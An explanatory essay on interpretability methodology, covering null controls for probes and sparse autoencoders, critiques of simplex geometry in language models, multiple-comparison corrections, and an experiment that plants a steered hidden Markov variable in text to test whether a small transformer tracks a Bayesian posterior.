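The random labels have to match the suspected shortcut, which is not always the word's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so only position remains informative. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control.

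### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. For each model, they compared the trained network with three random ones: the network before training, a copy with all its weights replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, and a copy that kept only the trained word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained network a fresh random vector at every token, so the same token received unrelated vectors each time it appeared.

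A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder based on the text that activated them and used its descriptions to predict where else each feature would be active. The score is the chance that the language model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Random networks scored about as well as trained ones, while the control stayed near 0.5. The 16 features that Heap and colleagues sampled from the trained 6.9-billion-weight model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, with an average of 0.85. An investigator couldn't tell from such scores alone whether the network had learned anything.

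Many features in the random networks score well because they respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". A random network still gives related vectors to every occurrence of a word, and features that detect one word are the easiest to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, and some of these broad features also score well. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find something of interest in trained networks, not that they find nothing.

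To test where the structure might come from, they also passed word vectors through a small untrained network. Autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs from fewer active features than the inputs required. Random layers may therefore make data look more neatly divided into features than it was.

Levinson's search in Gemma started from autoencoder features, and its random groups came from an autoencoder trained on the real network. A stricter test would train another autoencoder on an untrained copy of Gemma reading the same text and repeat the whole search. Any triangles found there would have to come from the text and the architecture.

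In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. On Gemma-2-2B, the partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, on how well descriptions fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

These figures overstate the baselines' performance, because no single baseline achieved all of them. The 0.73 comes from an autoencoder whose directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This limit leaves a lot of room for learning. For example, if r is the random start and f is a useful direction perpendicular to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. With frozen directions, the editing score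 fell to about 0.56.

Predicting a concept from one feature was the weaker test, because even frozen random directions scored 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A feature that seems to track "recipe" is therefore poor evidence if the investigator found it by searching the whole set.

### Simplices made of nonsense

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* reported that categories of animals form a simplex in Gemma-2B, and that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the direction from "animal" to "mammal". The researchers used the vectors with which the model scores each possible next token, after whitening them (rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction).

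In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on LessWrong in 2024, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on inputs that should not have produced the same structure. Five made-up categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects, also formed a simplex. Animal categories formed one even when the token vectors were random. Joy came out perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

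High-dimensional geometry explains these results. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2B's vectors, up to 2,049 points placed at random will form a simplex with probability one. The simplex is also nearly regular. The cosine between two random unit vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of

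1/√2,048 = 0.022

All pairs are therefore almost perpendicular and almost the same distance apart.

The hierarchy result can follow just as easily. Suppose whitening makes three token vectors a, b and c exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. If the three tokens form an invented category whose vector m is their average, then m·a and m·m are both 1/3. So m·(a − m) = 0, and the category is perpendicular to the step from the category to its member. (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but their argument works with the average.) The result holds only approximately in Gemma, which has far more tokens than dimensions.

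The critique shows that finding corners is not evidence of a concept, let alone a belief. A better test would use words left out of the average. A new mammal should lie towards the mammal corner, while a new member of a nonsense category should not tend to lie towards that category's corner.

Points inside the simplex are harder to get by accident. Golechha and colleagues cite a bound under which a simplex-like shape would need more than 10³⁰⁰ random corners before it was likely to contain another random point. But attention can put points there without computing a posterior, because it averages vectors, and an average lies between the vectors that went into it. If one corner stands for "heat" and another for "flask", the average over a text containing each word once is exactly halfway between them, at 0.5, while the correct posterior for a recipe is 0.2. Positions inside a simplex are evidence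 of a belief only if they match the posterior rather than the proportions of words.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they tested many small regions of the scan without correcting for the number of tests, some regions appeared to respond to the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and also a worse one, because structure in a random network can be far too strong to be chance, whereas the salmon result disappears with a statistical correction. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They would then report the uncertainty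 and test the result against specific alternatives.

The test is simple. An investigator applies the whole method to B random networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the lowest possible value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applies this to three probes, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly only at the middle layers. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Its random networks kept the trained word vectors, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the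 last layer, while trained layers kept it slightly higher, and the difference was clear in the final layers. Most of what the probe found was already in the word vectors, and the test measured only what the later layers added.

Random networks can't show which of several good explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an explanation identifiable if no other explanation answers the chosen questions equally well. Suppose two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Ordinary observations fit an explanation that mentions only the first component, only the second, or both. Forcing one component on while the input is off rules out the explanations that omit it. The same problem arises for beliefs in the food-science example, where an investigator can tell the two reasoners apart only by giving them more evidence.

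### Which null excludes what

A null control preserves some properties of the real data and destroys the one under test. Its value depends on what it preserves.

| Null control | What it preserves | False explanation it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise (equal variance in every direction) | number of points and dimensions | any cloud of points this size would look like this | some directions vary more than others |
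| Noise with matched covariance | variance and correlation of the coordinates | uneven variance alone produces the pattern | clusters, curves and word detectors |
| Untrained network | text and architecture | the pattern comes from the input, without learning | learned similarities between words |
| Shuffled labels | activations and frequency of each label | the probe can fit any labels this well | a shortcut such as length or vocabulary |
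| Model trained on data without the latent variable | architecture and ordinary training | learning the rest of the language is enough | other differences between the two datasets |

Isotropic noise is usually too weak a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that the directions autoencoders learn are also unevenly spread. When Korznikov and colleagues froze an autoencoder's directions, isotropic ones explained 43% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, while random ones with matched covariance explained 57%.

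Noise with the same covariance as the data has the same principal components, apart from sampling error. It would therefore reproduce the 99.7% of variance that Agarwal and colleagues found in two components of Pythia-410M, so that figure can't be evidence of anything beyond the covariance. Comparing the data with this noise is more useful for testing simplices, because Gaussian noise forms an ellipse in two dimensions and an investigator can check whether the real points fit a triangle better than the noise does.

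An untrained network is the natural control for claims about learning, and the untrained GPT-2 was the most informative baseline in the topic experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists randomly rotated activations as a null. This null is useful for claims about individual neurons, but not for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn to undo the rotation.

The control in the last row of the table addresses the question about beliefs most directly, because a network whose training never required tracking a variable shouldn't represent a posterior over it. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control when they probed transformers for topics from another transformer's training data. This control isn't feasible for ordinary English, since nobody can assemble a large collection of prose without topics or moods. It becomes possible when the investigator chooses the hidden variable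 and adds it to the text.

### Correcting for the search

An investigator looking for a direction related to uncertainty might test 100 principal components in each of 32 layers, for a total of 3,200 tests. Even if none of the components is related to uncertainty, about 160 tests will have p-values below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which several components of a BERT with random weights correlate significantly with the sentiment of film reviews, but not after correction for the number of tests.

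The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/3,200, or about 0.000016. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits an exploratory search that will be followed up.

Neither works well with a small set of random networks. A single test would need 63,999 of them to reach a p-value of 0.05/3,200. A better approach is to repeat the entire search on each random network and keep only its best score. If the real network's best score is higher than all of these, 19 random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.05. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this approach also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers.

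The repeated search has to include every choice the investigator made after seeing results. For Levinson's clusters, this would include the number of clusters, the number of corners, and the strength and position of the steering. Alternatively, the investigator can make all those choices on one half of the texts and run a single test on the other half. This removes the advantage of searching, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut present in both halves, so a direction that detects the word "flask" will pass on the new texts too.

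### Controls that remove the signal

A control can also be so strict that it misses real effects. Suppose the estimate of an effect lies, on average, three standard errors from zero. A single test at the 0.05 level would detect the effect about 85% of the time, but a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests would reduce that to about 15%.

Choosing the wrong null can be more misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the part-of-speech result doesn't mean BERT's early and late layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so the random networks have it too. Similarly, a trained network might hold an excellent posterior over topics and still show little gain over an untrained one, whose vectors already reflect the word counts.

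Once the prior and likelihoods are fixed, the posterior depends only on the words and their order. Subtracting everything that the full text can predict about an activation therefore removes anything that could be a belief. A control has to target a particular shortcut, such as word counts or the latest token, and leave the rest of the text free to vary.

Matched pairs of inputs can test whether a probe detects more than surface features. In Mess3, the sequences A, B, A and B, A, A contain the same letters and end with the same one, but the correct probability of state A is 0.86 after the first and 0.93 after the second. A probe that only counts letters or reads the last one would give the same answer for both. For prose, an investigator could compare "This step calls for butter, not agar, in the dish" with "This step calls for agar, not butter, in the dish". The two sentences contain the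 same words, and although nobody can calculate either posterior, a recipe should be more likely after the first than after the second.

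## A hidden variable planted in natural-looking text

The butter and agar sentences show which way a belief should move, but not how far. Jerpelea's experiment, released in August 2026, adds a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary prose so that the size of the correct change is also known. One language model wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it in one of eight ways. A smaller model then learned from the text without any information about the steering. Because Jerpelea designed the steering, an observer can compute the correct posterior over the eight possibilities at every token.

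### Writing under a changing influence

The teacher model, which wrote the text, was Google's Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea picked eight directions from a sparse autoencoder and added one of them to the teacher's activations at each token, weakly enough that the text still looked ordinary. The active direction is the hidden state. The eight directions are arranged in a ring, and a Markov chain determines which one is active. At each token, the direction stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changes to a neighbour on the ring, so each direction stays active for 20 tokens on average. Because the directions are unrelated in meaning, any trace of the ring inside the student should come from the order of the switches.

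The steering technique comes from *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026). Morgulis and Hewitt steered a teacher with one fixed vector, for example towards naming the owl as its favourite animal, while it wrote lists of random three-digit numbers. They then fine-tuned already trained students on 10,000 of these lists, and the students picked up the same preference. Jerpelea instead varies the steering within a document and trains the student from random weights.

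### Rebuilding the cache

When a transformer generates text, it normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them. Under steering, those cached vectors would depend on which direction was active when the teacher computed them. The next-token probabilities would then depend on the whole history of hidden states. After 100 tokens there are 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible histories, which is too many to average over.

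Jerpelea therefore rebuilt the cache from the text at every token, which removes the traces. The next token then depends only on the visible text and the current direction, and an observer who has the teacher needs just eight probabilities per token. If b(i) is the current belief in direction i and T(i,j) the probability of moving from i to j, the belief after token x is

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) T(i,j) P(x | text so far, direction j)

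This is the update used for Mess3, except that the likelihood now depends on all the preceding text. The steered teacher supplies these likelihoods, which are unknown for real prose.

This method takes much more computation than ordinary generation. To write 500 tokens, the teacher has to process about 250 times as many tokens as usual, because it processes the document again before adding each new token.

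Knowledge of the ring enters the calculation through the term T(i,j). Suppose an observer gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the other seven states. The table shows this belief after allowing for a possible switch, for two kinds of observer. One knows about the ring and considers both neighbours equally likely, while the other thinks a switch could lead anywhere.

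| State | Observer who knows the ring | Observer who expects uniform jumps |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Each neighbour of state 1 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Each of the other five | 0.014 | 0.021 |

If the next few words fit state 2 and state 5 equally well, the first observer favours state 2 by about 2.5 to 1 and the second has no preference.

### What the student learned

The student was a transformer with 110 million weights, trained on 400,000 of the steered documents. Jerpelea fitted linear probes to predict the optimal observer's posterior from the model's residual stream, with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was the true one at 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the optimal observer.

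The observer's own score is well below 100% because the text gives little evidence about the state. Jerpelea estimates that each token carries roughly 0.05 to 0.1 nats of information about it. That adds up to 1 to 2 nats over an average stay of 20 tokens in one state, but identifying one of eight equally likely states takes ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

An R² of 0.49 doesn't necessarily mean that the student updates badly. The observer knows the teacher's exact probabilities under each direction, whereas the student has to learn them from examples and has only a fraction as many weights as the teacher. The student's likelihoods are therefore imperfect, so its posterior would differ from the observer's even if it updated perfectly.

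The 0.49 also does not show that the student learned the chain. Jerpelea trained two control students, and the closer one learned from text in which a switch could lead to any state with equal probability. This control could not learn the ring, only what each direction does to the text and that a direction tends to persist, yet its R² was 0.41. Only the remaining 0.08, about a sixth of the original student's score, suggests knowledge of where the chain goes next.

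Before a document's first switch, the two students' results coincide in every layer, so they seem to recognise the eight directions equally well. The ring student's lead comes from tokens after a switch, when information about which states are likely to come next is useful.

Even the 0.08 could mean only that the student learned to remember the previous state and the probe added its neighbours. The previous state is a good clue to the new one in the ring text but not in the uniform text, so remembering it helps the ring student more. A probe fitted to ring posteriors could then learn by itself that traces of state 3 go with states 2 and 4. Jerpelea also plotted the probe's output along its principal components and found the same ring as in the observer's posteriors, but noisier. The plot adds little evidence beyond the R², since the probe was fitted to posteriors that already contained the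 ring.

### A ring drawn by averaging

Jerpelea also asked how the eight states are arranged in the student's residual stream. This arrangement is called concept geometry, while belief geometry describes how a point moves between the states as evidence comes in. To find the states' positions, Jerpelea averaged the activations at all tokens with the same true state. In the first two principal components, the eight averages formed a circle in the same order as the chain.

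Averaging can produce this circle even if the student doesn't represent one. Soon after the chain moves from state 3 to state 4, the student's activations still contain some of state 3, because attention draws on recent tokens. Every switch into state 4 comes from state 3 or state 5, so the average for state 4 contains a little of both neighbours and nothing extra from the other states.

A small amount of this is enough. Give the eight states perpendicular vectors v₁ to v₈ of equal length, so that no state is closer to one than to another, and mix in 15% of each neighbour:

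average for state i = vᵢ + 0.15 (vᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ₊₁)

Without the mixing, the plane in which the states form a ring in the true order would hold 2/7 of the variance (29%), the same as the plane for any other order. The mixing raises its share to 44%, more than that of any other plane. Principal component analysis picks out the plane with the most variance, so it shows a ring.

The same artifact may account for a better-known result. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave language models random walks over a graph whose points were unrelated words, and found that the words' representations came to mirror the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduced this in Llama-3.1-8B with 16 words on a four-by-four grid. It then assigned random vectors to the words and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, which produced a clear grid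 after one round.

Experiments on the model itself support the same conclusion. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token, which in a random walk is always a neighbour on the grid. Disabling the 32 strongest of these heads disrupted the grid, while disabling the 32 strongest induction heads left it intact but reduced the total probability on valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40. The grid can therefore remain even when the model does the task badly. It is still unexplained why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since the copying heads work from the start of the text.

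### First of 2,520

Jerpelea removed the artifact by recomputing the averages from only the tokens before each document's first switch, which no earlier state can affect. The circle in the first two principal components then disappeared.

A ring could still exist in some other plane, so Jerpelea searched for one directly. If μᵢ is the average for state i, measured from the centre of all eight, the test looks for two vectors u and v such that

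μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

At layer 11, this pattern explained 38% of the variance among the averages. Jerpelea then refitted it for all 7!/2 = 2,520 arrangements of eight states on a ring, counting rotations and reflections as the same. The true order ranked first, whereas in both control students it ranked somewhere in the middle.

This null is well chosen because it changes only which states are assumed to be neighbours. The true order would come first by luck with probability 1 in 2,520 (0.0004), or at most 0.005 after allowing for a choice among a dozen layers. The effect is modest, though, because the pattern explains exactly 2/7 (29%) of the variance when averaged over all 2,520 orders, whatever the data. The 38% should therefore be compared with 29% rather than zero.

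Two other observations are consistent with the ring. Neighbouring states have the most similar averages and the most opposed probe directions. These observations are hardly independent, since a probe that has to separate two similar states will naturally use what distinguishes them.

Jerpelea suggests that the ring isn't the dominant pattern because the planted variable matters so little to the student. Most of the residual stream is used for ordinary language, and the eight directions may already belong to other groupings that arrange them differently.

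None of this tests the posterior, because each average combines thousands of tokens and discards any differences in the student's uncertainty between them. A network could arrange its states on a ring without representing a graded belief about which one is active. It could also represent the posterior perfectly with no ring among the states, because the eight corners of a simplex can all be equally far apart.

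The two geometries are also hard to separate in the other direction, because beliefs in a simplex with equally spaced corners can produce a ring pattern. Restricting the test to tokens before the first switch removes traces of earlier states, but the reader doesn't know that no switch has happened. A Bayesian reader who knows the ring will therefore always give the neighbours some extra probability, as in the earlier table. Suppose that before the first switch such a reader's average belief is 0.60 for the true state, 0.10 for each neighbour and 0.04 for each of the other five. The average beliefs for the eight states would then have 40% of their variance in the ring pattern, close to what Jerpelea measured.

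The ring may therefore be a by-product of the student's beliefs rather than a separate property of its concepts. That would support the belief hypothesis more than it would support Jerpelea's claim that the chain shapes the concepts themselves. One could check by rerunning the ring test on tokens where the optimal observer is almost certain of the state. The ring should fade on those tokens if it comes from beliefs and remain if it comes from concepts.

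### How natural, and how much it shows

The text is more realistic than any other test data with a known exact posterior, but ordinary English doesn't contain the hidden variable. Jerpelea accepts that the experiment has the same main limitation as the earlier toy studies, because it shows only that transformers learn such a structure when someone has planted it. It is still an open question whether ordinary prose contains variables that behave like this and whether large models track them.

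The planted variable isn't perfectly isolated either. The autoencoder directions may themselves be latent variables, or attributes of other latent variables that the teacher already uses. For example, if one direction made the text more formal, a student could track formality through a general mechanism and get part of the posterior as a side effect.

The study also lacks some controls that are easier to run. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and probed them for the correct belief. In the easiest version, the R² was 0.925, but the trained network's divergence from the correct belief was 0.029, compared with 0.032 for an untrained network and 0.027 for a probe on the last four symbols. Jerpelea's uniform-jump student is a stricter control than an untrained network for the question about the ring, but an untrained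 student and a probe on recent words would show how much of the 0.41 requires training.

Because the chain rarely changes state, a running tally of recent words is a serious alternative explanation. A program that scored each word for each direction and added up the scores, giving older words less weight, would produce totals that correlate well with the posterior. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found something close to this in a one-layer transformer trained on a three-state process. A rule that applies fixed weights to the last eight symbols almost exactly reproduced the network's output weights. They also gave symbols from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models' predictions generally approached the Bayesian optimum as the context grew, but no single algorithm matched those predictions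 in every setting.

The largest omission is a test of whether the student uses its belief. Jerpelea reports no interventions and describes the evidence on concept geometry as correlational. Decoding alone can mislead. In one experiment in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, supervised fine-tuning left part of a belief 98% as decodable as before, but the network's decisions responded to that part only 15% as strongly.

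A planted variable makes such a test unusually exact. If an investigator sets the student's belief to b, the correct probability of the next word w is

P(w) = Σₖ b(k) P(w | text so far, direction k)

and the steered teacher supplies every term on the right except b. X ran the equivalent test on the four-state processes, replacing an activation with the average for a chosen state. At medium difficulty, this cut the divergence from the correct prediction from 0.385 to 0.188, while the average for a wrong state left it at 0.394. Where the symbols revealed little about the state, the right and wrong averages worked equally well. With only 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token, Jerpelea's variable might turn out to be nearer that end of the range.

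### Planting variables in larger models

No one appears to have published a replication of Jerpelea's experiment or a version with a larger student. The obvious way to scale it up is to mix steered documents into the training data of a bigger model, and there is a precedent for inserting documents this way. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens of English. They trained one version of each model on ordinary data and another on data with 818,000 inserted sequences, about twice the number of documents in Jerpelea's corpus. The insertions did no measurable harm to the models' general abilities.

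Those insertions were meant to be memorised. Wei and colleagues repeated some of them up to 256 times, whereas planted documents would all have to differ, or the model could memorise them without inferring anything. Dilution would also be a greater problem. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens. If planted text made up the same share, and knowing the planted state saved 0.1 nats per steered token, tracking the state perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.00008 nats. A model might never learn to do so, and a failure to find the posterior would therefore be weak evidence about variables that affect the loss more.

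Models that saw the insertions only in the first quarter of training had lost them by the end, while those that saw them in the last quarter retained more than usual. An investigator would therefore probably want to spread the steered documents throughout training or keep them for the end. The comparison would need at least three models: one trained on the ring, one on uniform jumps and one on text without steering.

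Fine-tuning an existing model would take far less compute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students fine-tuned on steered text always learned the teacher's steering vector, even when their stated preferences didn't change, and became better at predicting such text. But a single fixed vector is only a bias. If eight directions took turns steering the text, a fine-tuned student might learn only their average. To do better, it would have to infer which direction is active, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

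Jerpelea proposes several extensions, including planting several chains at once, as Shai and colleagues did with artificial symbols when they found factored representations. Another is to use states that are already related in meaning, such as colours, and link them in an order unrelated to their similarity. If the chain shapes concepts, the model's representations of the colours should partly rearrange to match that order.

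The most ambitious proposal uses a variable that English already has, perhaps a syntactic one, instead of planting one. An investigator would estimate from a training corpus how often each value of the variable follows each other value, then use those rates to predict how the values are arranged in the activations of a real model such as OLMo, whose training data is public. The investigator would make this prediction before anyone looked at the activations, which could then prove it wrong.
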